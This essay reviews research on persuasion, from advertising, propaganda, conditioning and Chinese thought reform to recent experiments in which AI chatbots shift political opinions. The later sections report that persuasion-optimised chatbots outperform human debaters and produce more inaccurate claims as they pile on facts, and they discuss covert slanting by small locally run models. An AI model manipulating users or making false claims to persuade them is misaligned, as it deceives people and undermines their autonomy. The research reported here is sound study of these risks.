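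Commercial advertising has a weaker record than its reputation suggests. In the 1960s the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising from market to market and found that sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less. It then cut advertising in most of its markets. In an experiment with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, people assigned to see a retailer's ads bought 3% more than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

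### Election campaigns and the Russian accounts

Modern election campaigns have little measurable effect on which candidate people choose. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated an average effect of zero. They also ran nine new experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average was again zero. Contact long before election day sometimes changed people's preferences, but the effect faded before they voted.

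In one exception to the null result, the canvassing organisation Working America used early experiments to find out which voters would respond, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. Some voters can therefore be persuaded even when the average effect is zero, but campaigns usually can't identify them.

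Advertisements have a slightly larger effect when researchers question people straight after showing them the ads. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, mostly using ads from the 2016 presidential race. On average, one ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero. The effects varied little with who had paid for the ad or which party the viewer supported. In 20 earlier experiments, Coppock (2016) found that political information moved attitudes in its direction in every subgroup, and that the change lasted at least ten days in most cases. This seems to conflict with the negative effect of Nazi radio, although the German study compared places, where neighbours could influence each other, while Coppock's participants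 answered alone.

Russia's covert Twitter campaign in 2016, in which accounts posed as ordinary Americans, was in some ways a modern equivalent of the AIDS rumour, but this time researchers could see who had been exposed. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users before and after the election and worked out which posts could have appeared in their feeds. In the last month of the election campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the exposure was among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote as the Russian operators wanted. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting, and Schroeder and colleagues concede that the Russian campaign had no detectable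 effect.

The study did not randomly assign exposure, so it can't exclude a small effect. It also covered only Twitter and did not test whether Russia's theft and release of Democratic emails affected the election. It does show that propaganda can get a large total number of views even when most people see very little of it.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. In a campaign experiment, researchers add one conversation or advertisement to months of messages from both sides. The Fox News study compares having the channel for up to four years with not having it. Rival campaigns may also cancel each other out, so two sides could each be persuasive without either gaining much. Fox News is therefore probably a better comparison than a leaflet for a chatbot that quietly favoured one party over several years.

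Research on advertising going back to 1912 has found diminishing returns from showing people the same ad many times. A news channel can apply the same slant to new material every day, which is closer to the continuous propaganda Ellul had in mind.

The most effective broadcasters also faced little competition. For most Rwandans, radio was the only source of news. On the morning after the president's assassination, the state station apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported what was happening. In Russia in 1999, all but one of the major television networks supported the government, and the independent one had its largest effect on people who knew less about politics and used fewer other sources. Still, breaking a monopoly does not reliably change behaviour. Danning cites a study that found no association between access to West German television and protests in East Germany.

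The effect of a message also depends on what people already know or believe. In one American study, seeing one extra television advertisement a week for a new yogurt had the same effect as a ten-cent price cut among households that had seldom tried it, but only about a fifth of that effect among households that knew the product. Most voters in a presidential election are like the second group, because they already know the candidates. Political messages can also increase support for the opposing side. Danning describes research which found that Serbian radio increased support for extreme nationalist parties in the Croatian villages that could receive it.

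Hiding the source may be most useful when people would otherwise discount the message. The newspaper endorsements in the table had more effect when a paper backed a candidate it would not normally support, presumably because readers could not attribute the endorsement to habit. Investment analysts often work for firms that do business with the companies they recommend. Large institutional investors ignored advice to buy from analysts with this conflict of interest, but small investors followed it as readily as advice from other analysts. Small investors apparently didn't allow for the conflict, even though they could have discovered it. A persuader may therefore gain little by hiding an interest that most of the audience would overlook anyway.

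Propaganda can also work by coercion, which affects behaviour without convincing anyone. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang showed Chinese participants crude messages from a current state campaign. The messages worsened their opinion of the regime, but also made them less willing to protest. Huang argues that a government demonstrates its power by being able to impose such messages on everybody, whether or not people believe them. Similarly, Chinese students with more exposure to political education are no more satisfied with the system of government, but they think the state is stronger and are less willing to join in dissent.

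Subtler propaganda can persuade as well. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* reports that emotional nationalist videos increased anti-foreign feeling among Chinese viewers, and that the effect remained five to seven days later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its wartime actions. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, list several other ways propaganda may work, including capturing attention and "presumed influence", where people respond to the effect they think propaganda has on others.

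Intimidation depends on people knowing that the message comes from someone powerful. The operators of a secretly slanted chatbot could not intimidate users without revealing themselves, so they would have to rely on persuasion or on controlling what users see. But the best evidence that propaganda can change behaviour on a large scale comes from Germany and Rwanda, where people also knew what the state might do to them.

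## What conditioning and coercive indoctrination achieved

Conditioning and coercive indoctrination work quite differently, and researchers have studied both long enough to say roughly what each can do. In the early 1950s many Americans believed that Communist governments had found something much stronger than propaganda, and the journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" for it. A common but mostly wrong explanation was that Soviet and Chinese jailers had learned to condition people as the physiologist Ivan Pavlov had conditioned dogs.

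### Learning what predicts what

In classical conditioning, which Pavlov made famous, a dog comes to salivate at a sound that regularly precedes food. If the sound is then repeated without food, the salivation fades, a process called extinction. The salivation often returns for a while after a rest, so the dog has not simply forgotten.

It isn't enough for two events to happen together. In the 1960s Robert Rescorla gave rats electric shocks during a tone, but gave some of them shocks just as often when there was no tone. Those rats learned little fear of the tone, because it did not help them predict the shocks. In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner summarised many such findings in an equation:

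ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

Here V is how strongly the animal expects the outcome, ΔV is the change in V after one pairing, and λ is the highest V that the outcome can produce. α and β depend on how noticeable the signal and the outcome are. If λ is 100, αβ is 0.3 and V starts at 0, the first pairing adds 30, the second 21 and the third about 15. Learning slows as the outcome becomes less surprising. When several signals occur together, V is the total expectation they produce, so the animal learns almost nothing about a new signal if an old one already predicts the outcome. Anyone who wanted to condition the public this way would have to control which signals regularly accompany which outcomes, in lives already full of other signals.

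The American psychologist John B. Watson thought psychology should aim to predict and control behaviour, and, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, he saw practical uses in Pavlov's work. In 1920 Watson and Rosalie Rayner described an experiment on a baby they called Albert, who at first played with a white rat without fear. They then struck a steel bar with a hammer behind him each time he touched the rat. After several repetitions, Albert cried and crawled away when he saw the rat, even without the noise. A rabbit, a dog and a fur coat also distressed him.

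The Little Albert experiment is one of the most famous in psychology, but it is weak evidence. It had one child and no comparison group, and Watson conceded that the fear was neither strong nor lasting. In a 1979 review, Ben Harris called the results "interesting but uninterpretable". Historians still disagree about whether Albert was healthy or had a serious brain condition. *Behaviour Therapy and Behaviour Modification Background and Development* reports that attempts to replicate the experiment failed. Later experiments on adult volunteers, usually with mild shocks, are much better evidence that people can learn fears through conditioning.

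### Rewards that come unpredictably

B. F. Skinner took little from Watson. In *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner*, he recalled that Watson "had very few results to offer". Skinner studied operant conditioning, in which an animal gets food only if it does something. A hungry rat presses a lever by accident, gets a food pellet, and soon presses often. The experimenter can build up more complicated behaviour by rewarding anything close to it and then gradually demanding more.

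Skinner began rewarding only some of the rats' lever presses partly because he was running short of pellets, which he had to make himself. He started giving the rats a pellet at most once a minute, and they kept pressing. He and Charles Ferster later published a long study of these schedules of reinforcement. On a variable-ratio schedule, the reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions, so working faster brings it sooner, and animals work very fast. Slot machines pay out in roughly this way. On a variable-interval schedule, a reward becomes available after an unpredictable time and waits until the animal next responds. Pressing faster gains little, but the animal can't know when the reward is ready, so it keeps checking at a steady rate.

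Behaviour learned on either schedule continues for a long time after the rewards stop, partly because the animal cannot easily tell a bad run from the end of the rewards. If a lever has delivered food on every press, one failure shows that something has changed. But if each press has a one in 20 chance of delivering food, 20 failures in a row will happen 36% of the time, and 60 in a row about 5% of the time. The animal has also often kept pressing after failures and eventually got food.

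Skinner's methods also work on people, at least when someone controls access to things they want. In the 1960s, staff at a psychiatric hospital gave a patient cigarettes when she held a broom, and she began carrying it for much of the day. A psychiatrist who had not been told why she carried the broom interpreted it as a symbol. She gave it up after the cigarettes stopped. *Behaviour Therapy and Behaviour Modification Background and Development* points out that such experiments show that rewards can produce odd behaviour, but not that odd behaviour usually starts that way.

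People also respond to what they think the rules are. In 1966 Arnold Kaufman, Alan Baron and Rosemarie Kopp put volunteers on the same variable-interval schedule but told them different things about how they would earn money. They worked at rates that suited what they had been told, even though this was often wrong. Unlike a pigeon, which has only the rewards to go on, a person may trust an instruction over the rewards for a long time.

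### Can conditioning work unnoticed?

In 1955 Joel Greenspoon reported an experiment in which he asked students to say whatever words came to mind, and murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun. The students began to say more plural nouns. Greenspoon excluded the few who could explain the connection, so the rest had apparently been influenced without realising it.

Other psychologists suspected that he had not questioned the students thoroughly enough. Researchers who used longer interviews in similar experiments found that more people had noticed something, and that the rest learned little. In 1961, Don Dulany found that some participants thought the murmur meant they should stay on one topic. Someone who says "diamonds", hears approval and continues with "rubies" and "pearls" will produce plural nouns while following a mistaken theory. These people couldn't state the experimenter's rule,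 but they were consciously trying to please him.

William Brewer reviewed this research in 1974 in a chapter called "There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans". He argued that adults in these experiments work out what to expect and act on it. If an experimenter convinces a volunteer that there will be no more shocks, the fear response often drops at once, whereas an automatic habit should fade gradually. In some experiments, a warning produced the response without any shocks.

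Recent work supports Brewer on most measures but perhaps not on simple reflexes. *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning* (2026) found no sign of learned fear, in behaviour or in the brain's electrical activity, among people who had not noticed which signal came before something unpleasant. It did not test learning from rewards and could not rule out effects on slower bodily responses. In *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, changes in sweating depended on awareness but changes in the startle reflex did not. *In the Blink of an Eye* describes a startle effect that appeared within 100 milliseconds of the signal, which suggests an automatic process. So a person may learn to flinch without knowing why, though this is far from changing their politics.

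Awareness is also hard to measure. People forget what they noticed if researchers ask too late, and strict definitions of awareness can miss partial knowledge. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* discusses an earlier experiment in which six of ten supposedly unaware participants had learned something about the connection.

Evaluative conditioning, the kind of conditioning most relevant to persuasion, changes what people like. *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* (Stahl, Bena and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an unfamiliar soda that people like better after seeing it with pleasant pictures. Much advertising appears to rely on this effect. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2010) combined 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a laboratory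 effect. It was larger when people were aware of the pairings, and when attitudes were measured by questionnaire rather than indirectly.

Michael Olson and Russell Fazio reported in 2001 that such learning could happen without awareness. Their participants watched a stream of images for a particular target while cartoon characters appeared beside pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. Tal Moran and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 1,478 people. They found a small effect when they excluded aware participants using the original test, but none when they used any of three other tests. The original test probably missed some aware participants.

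Experiments with very brief pairings support the same conclusion. In *Subliminal influence on preferences*, Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017) paired images with sounds that people liked or disliked. The sounds changed people's liking for images shown for a full second, but not for images shown too briefly to see clearly. In *Learning to Dislike Chocolate*, which paired chocolate with unpleasant pictures, participants correctly identified whether the accompanying pictures were pleasant or unpleasant 91% of the time. Those who did best also reported the least favourable attitudes to chocolate. That correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment, since people who had come to dislike chocolate might have guessed that the pictures were unpleasant.

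### Popcorn and hidden words

James Vicary, a market researcher, did much to popularise the belief in subliminal advertising. In 1957 he announced that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films at a New Jersey cinema, and that popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. He never published proper data, and in 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little to be meaningful. Most researchers now think he invented the results.

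Subliminal self-help tapes sold well for decades afterwards. In 1991, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave volunteers tapes that supposedly improved either memory or self-esteem, but swapped the labels for half of them. After a month, the hidden messages had no specific effect, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

Laboratory studies have since found a few modest effects under favourable conditions. Johan Karremans and colleagues reported in 2006 that flashing an iced tea brand's name made people more likely to choose that brand, but only if they were already thirsty. Such findings don't always replicate. In *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation*, researchers flashed words about being with other people and, for one group, gave those words negative associations. Participants recognised the flashed words no more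 often than words they had never seen. The group given the negative associations took about 3% longer over a task, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Behavioral Priming* lists three things a person influenced "without awareness" may fail to notice: the stimulus, their own response, or the connection between them. The paper re-examined a famous experiment in which students unscrambled sentences containing words about old age and then walked more slowly down a corridor. The students could see the words but supposedly did not notice their influence. When walking speed was timed automatically, the slowing appeared only in a second experiment, where the people running the sessions expected it. People probably miss such connections very often in daily life, but that alone does not make the influence strong.

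### Confession and reform in prison

If conditioning is weak on people who can look around and ask questions, someone might try to prevent them from doing either. Edgar Schein, in *Brainwashing*, traces the word to the Chinese *hsi nao* and says it best fits what the Chinese Communists called thought reform. Writers soon used it much more loosely, and the CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* criticized its use for everything from mass education to the intensive re-education of a few selected individuals.

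The CIA commissioned two doctors at Cornell, Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, to study how Communists interrogated and indoctrinated prisoners, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*. *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (Hinkle and Wolff, 1956) found that the Soviet police had inherited most of their methods from the Tsar's police. The methods involved no secret science, and no psychiatrists or psychologists had designed them. Schein also thought it very doubtful that Communist methods were connected with Pavlov's work.

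Soviet interrogators usually wanted a confession they could use at a trial. They kept the prisoner cold and short of sleep, with nobody to talk to but the interrogator, who rejected whatever he said. Hinkle and Wolff thought that people in this position first try every reasonable way out, then become agitated, and finally grow dejected and dependent on anyone who offers help. The interrogator would then suggest a half-truth, for instance that a harmless conversation with a diplomat had technically been spying. If the prisoner agreed, he got relief and some friendliness.

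Chinese prisons tried to change prisoners' beliefs, and relied more on other prisoners to do it. They put a newcomer in a crowded cell with six or eight prisoners who were further along in reforming themselves, and whose progress depended on his. His cellmates criticised him all day, and sometimes beat him or kept him awake. He had no privacy, no letters from home and no news except from Communist sources. Schein divides what followed into "unfreezing", in which the prisoner lost confidence in his old idea of himself, and "changing", in which he came to identify with one or more cellmates and began to judge his past by their standards. He wrote a confession, they rejected it, and he wrote another. It took months or years for them to accept him, and some prisoners then felt something like a religious conversion.

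Schein emphasizes the cellmates' unanimity. One person who calls you a criminal may be mistaken, but several people who seem to have reached the same view independently are much harder to dismiss. Some cellmates also sincerely wanted to help, and Hinkle and Wolff thought a newcomer responded to this as much as to the rejection and brutality.

Lasting conversions were rare. Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 Western civilians went through the full process, and few of them came out espousing Communism. Hinkle and Wolff found that, before their arrest, the best-known converts spoke Chinese, felt little attachment to their own countries, sympathised with socialism and had chosen to stay in China after the revolution. Most of them returned to roughly their old positions within several months of release, once they could talk to friends and check what they had been told. Existing sympathies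 had also mattered for propaganda in Germany, where antisemitic broadcasts worked mainly in places that were already antisemitic.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals in Hong Kong for *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). He divided the Westerners into the obviously confused, apparent converts and apparent resisters, and visited some of them again a few years later. He judged that the thought reform programme had failed to turn Westerners into Communists, though many were still troubled by it. A few people in both Lifton's and Schein's work kept some of their new beliefs. Schein thought this depended on how well the beliefs fitted the rest of a person's values, and on whether people at home supported them.

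None of these researchers had a control group, and they could interview only people whom China had released. Their accounts agree closely on the main points, even though Lifton worked separately from Hinkle and Wolff. The effect on Chinese citizens, who could not leave, is harder to judge. Schein noted widespread conformity, but also a burst of criticism when Mao briefly invited it.

### The prisoners in Korea

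Communist forces captured 7,190 Americans in the Korean War, of whom 2,730 died in the camps and 4,428 came home, according to the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War's *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955). Twenty-one, about one in 200 of the survivors, chose to stay with the Communists. The committee thought that few of them were sincere converts. Several had informed on other prisoners and had good reason to fear going home. One Briton and 325 South Koreans also stayed, according to Anzac Portal's *Other prisoners*.

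Most of these men did not go through thought reform as Schein describes it. Their captors separated them from their officers, removed natural leaders, recruited informers, withheld most letters and made them attend lectures. They rewarded cooperation with food, fruit, cigarettes and freedom of movement, and took these away when prisoners resisted. This use of reward and punishment was close to operant conditioning, and it changed what prisoners did much more than what they believed. Between 10% and 70% of them collaborated, depending on the definition, but Schein found "virtually none" who converted to Communism.

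The most notorious collaboration was a set of confessions to germ warfare, which the United States denied carrying out. Interrogators pressured 78 American airmen to confess, and 38 did. Some gave in almost at once, while others held out through months of brutality. Hinkle and Wolff report that neither rank, education, religion nor the severity of the treatment predicted who would confess. Bryn Mawr College's *Albert Biderman* reports that a psychologist who studied such confessions for the Air Force believed the men said what their interrogators wanted to hear so that the torture would stop.

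The American government had an interest in playing down the number of converts, and the committee openly offered its figures as reassurance. But the number of prisoners who stayed was public. Refusing to go home was also a poor measure of belief. Chang reports in *The Hijacked War* that about two thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan instead of returning to China. Counting refusals as evidence of brainwashing would imply that the camps run by the United Nations side were far better at it than the Communist ones. Many of these men had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists absorbed them, and anti-Communist prisoners used violence to control some of the compounds. Chang asks whether the choice was free at all.

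### MKUltra

The CIA went on looking for something stronger. Its MKUltra programme sought materials that could be used secretly "to control human behavior", according to the CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963). Stansfield Turner, the agency's director, told the Senate in 1977 that the programme had run from 1953 to 1964. His *Prepared Statement* announced the discovery of seven boxes of its records. The programme covered many projects, and Turner said in the CIA's *Statement of Director of Central Intelligence* later that year that some had nothing to do with behaviour. Wolff, who had found no secret science in Communist prisons, headed a foundation through which the CIA paid for some of the research.

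Bunk, a history website, lists records of LSD tests on Americans who did not know they were being tested, and of a plan to give large doses to federal prisoners. Frank Olson, an Army scientist, fell to his death from a New York hotel window in 1953, days after CIA officers gave him LSD without his knowledge.

The surviving CIA records do not describe a working method of mind control. A 1952 report from an earlier programme called the use of drugs and hypnosis on suspected double agents "successful" because the men regressed and later remembered nothing. But confusing a man and erasing his memory does not show that he can be made to carry out orders, and the people who called it a success had done it themselves. Senior CIA officials destroyed most of the MKUltra files in 1973, so a success recorded only in those files, or never recorded, remains possible. It would be strange, though, for the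 agency to find such a technique and then close the programme. MKUltra did contribute to coercive interrogation. The National Security Archive notes that the CIA's 1963 interrogation manual drew on it, and prisoners in Vietnam and elsewhere suffered the results.

### What each method requires

The methods differ most in how much of a person's life someone has to control.

| Method | What the persuader must control | Time needed | What changes | How long it lasts |
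|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Which events reliably occur together | A few pairings or more | Fears and reflexes | Fades if the signal stops predicting anything, but can return |
| Evaluative conditioning | What people see or hear alongside a product or person | Minutes in a laboratory | How much people like it, usually when they notice the pairing | Weaker once the pairings stop |
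| Operant conditioning | A reward people want, and when they get it | Minutes to months | How often they do something | Fades without rewards, slowly if these were unpredictable |
| Subliminal messages | What appears on a screen people are already watching | Fractions of a second | Little, and mainly choices they were already inclined to make | Probably brief |
| Forced confession | The prisoner's body, sleep and contacts | Days to months | What the prisoner says and signs | Often ends with release |
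| Thought reform | Captivity, companions and all sources of information | Months to years | Behaviour, and sometimes beliefs | Mostly gone within months of release |

The strongest of these methods are impossible to hide from the people who undergo them, and those that can be hidden have had little or no effect on what people think. A prisoner in Peking, for example, knew who held him and what they wanted, even if he did not understand how his views were shifting.

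Operant conditioning is harder to classify because it needs neither captivity nor secrecy. It does need a source of rewards that people come back to, such as a casino, a feed or a chatbot. Gamblers may keep playing even when they know the odds. Telling them how the machine works would remove the deception but not change the reward schedule, so awareness probably protects people less against habits than against hidden messages. Access to similar rewards elsewhere protects them better, and the captors in Korea took care to prevent it.

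## How far a conversation with an AI moves opinions and actions

A chatbot user can close the window at any moment, so the operator has far less control than an interrogator and has to rely mainly on what the chatbot writes. Until recently there was little evidence that AI wrote more persuasively than people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that in 2023 Guanxiong Huang and Sai Wang combined 121 experiments with about 54,000 participants and found AI and human communicators about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI worse at changing what people intended to do.

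Those experiments came before chatbots that can keep up an argument about almost any subject. Most newer studies are survey experiments, so they test what happens once someone is talking to a chatbot.

### Voters and policy issues

About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, 2025). They instructed the chatbot to be respectful, stick to facts and address each person's stated political preferences. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements that researchers had tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump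 chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that the effect reached double digits in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The US presidential race produced the smallest shifts, perhaps because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris.

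One of the journal's referees, commenting on an early version of the paper, pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had switched sides. Another noted that the researchers had not measured turnout or donations, and that people willing to chat to an AI for several minutes may be unusually open to its arguments. Nature Asia (2025) adds that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would carry over to a real campaign.

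Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had not found interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but a difference of three points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

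Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in pre-training computing power adding about 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used about 56,000 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, much like a system Burtell and Woodside had imagined. This method added 2.3 points to the effect of two freely available models, which had started at 7.3, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial models. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the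 most persuasive earlier conversations had no measurable benefit.

The gain for the smallest model probably matters most for covert persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so someone could use it without an AI company being able to see or refuse the request.

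The size of the shift also depended on the model's instructions. The researchers tried eight, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens before arguing. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction. Information about the individual user added less than half a point on average. When the researchers combined the most effective settings, they estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start.

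### Against campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with advertisements tested in other experiments, with different participants and settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a more direct comparison. In August 2025 they randomly assigned some Americans to watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and others to discuss the proposal with one of four chatbots. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

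The researchers planned the same comparison for an argument against raising the minimum wage, but because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers therefore used the advertisement's effect from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The resulting estimates were 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots.

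These are very large effects for political messages, partly because Chen and colleagues, like Velez and colleagues in their imaginary referendum, counted anyone who moved from neutral to mild agreement as a new supporter. The chatbots also had more room to make their case, writing a median of 614 words, several times what an actor can say in a minute. A campaign can show a short video to someone who has no interest in politics, but it would struggle to get that person to read 614 words. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation is more persuasive than an advertisement for people who will sit through either, but not how many people a campaign could get to do so.

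In a second experiment in November 2025, the chatbots argued against whatever view each participant already held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people from support to non-support or the reverse, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5, 14.7% for Gemini 3 and 11.8% for Grok 4. All four were more persuasive when arguing for the more liberal position. The researchers could not tell whether the models argued that side better or whether the conservatives in their sample were easier to persuade.

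### Against canvassers and champion debaters

A skilled person is a harder test for AI than an advertisement, because a person can reply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a series of contests on ten British policy issues between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants were not told whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

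The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders to compare with the AI. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people recruited online and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues they thought they could argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations each.

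| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

The AI also won over more opponents. Of the people who disagreed with the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. The most persuasive individual human was about four points below the AI's average.

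The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much they had changed someone's mind in each of their earlier conversations, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then made about 50% more claims than before, but their persuasiveness improved by so little that the change could be due to chance.

When the researchers made the AI wait and keep its messages short, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it had written 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters had written about 54 and taken a minute and a half. The slowed AI still had longer conversations than the debaters, with 6.4 exchanges on average compared with 4.7. By a rough calculation, it wrote about a quarter more in total, so a strict word limit might have put the debaters slightly ahead.

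Some features of the chat interface may have made the human persuaders less effective. They could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, and canvassers could not use their voice or facial expressions. But the humans do not seem to have used the wrong style for the medium. In most of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

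There is no reason to slow down an AI's text on a website. Speech may be different, because people can't follow 300 words in a second. If the AI's advantage comes from speed, it could be much smaller over the telephone, though a pleasant synthetic voice might bring other advantages.

### A high volume of claims

In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of fact-checkable claims it made, meaning statements that someone could look up. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between humans and AI.

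Slowing the AI down also lowered participants' ratings of the conversation. Ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much participants had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. This is what one would expect if the AI persuaded people mainly by supplying information.

In the 19-model study, each extra claim was similarly associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion across the eight kinds of instruction. When Lin and colleagues stopped their chatbot from using facts, it became much less persuasive.

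This evidence does not quite isolate the effect of the claims. A longer message contains more of everything, and a model barred from mentioning facts might argue badly for other reasons, as Chen and colleagues point out. In the debater study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, but the researchers could not say why. People may weigh each claim separately, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. They may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong.

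Chen and colleagues tested the instruction that had worked best in the 19-model study, which was to supply facts. In their experiments, it made no difference on average. GPT-5's persuasive effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0, and the older GPT-4.1 also did worse. Claude and Grok did slightly better, but their gains could be due to chance.

The researchers then had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten features that might explain the results. Citing named sources and numbers was not associated with opinion change. Urging people to do something, such as calling their representative, had the strongest positive association, while openly rebutting people's views was associated with smaller shifts. These associations are hard to interpret because a chatbot may suggest calling a representative to someone who already seems convinced, and may argue more with someone who keeps disagreeing.

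The two sets of findings may be compatible. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the sources and numbers were, but did not count claims. GPT-5 might make plenty of claims without being told to, and telling it to concentrate on evidence might have removed something else that made it persuasive. Even if so, an instruction found to increase persuasion in one generation of models can reduce it in the next.

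Another explanation is that AI sounds more certain. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more words like "completely" and "totally" than human persuaders did, and that this partly accounted for its advantage. Sounding certain probably does not explain the newer results, because in the debater study the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won.

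### Persuasion and accuracy

If the number of claims persuades people, a persuader has a reason to keep making them after the good ones run out. In the 19-model study, 81% of claims were accurate by the researchers' measure, but instructing the newer GPT-4o to supply facts lowered its accurate share from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of settings produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on voters, suspects that a chatbot pushed for more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

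The false claims may have been a side effect rather than the reason people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found that, for a given number of claims, having more false ones was not associated with more persuasion.

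False claims don't seem to hurt a persuader much either. In the debater study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to how strongly participants felt their partner had lied. People who heard inaccurate claims also felt they had learned just as much.

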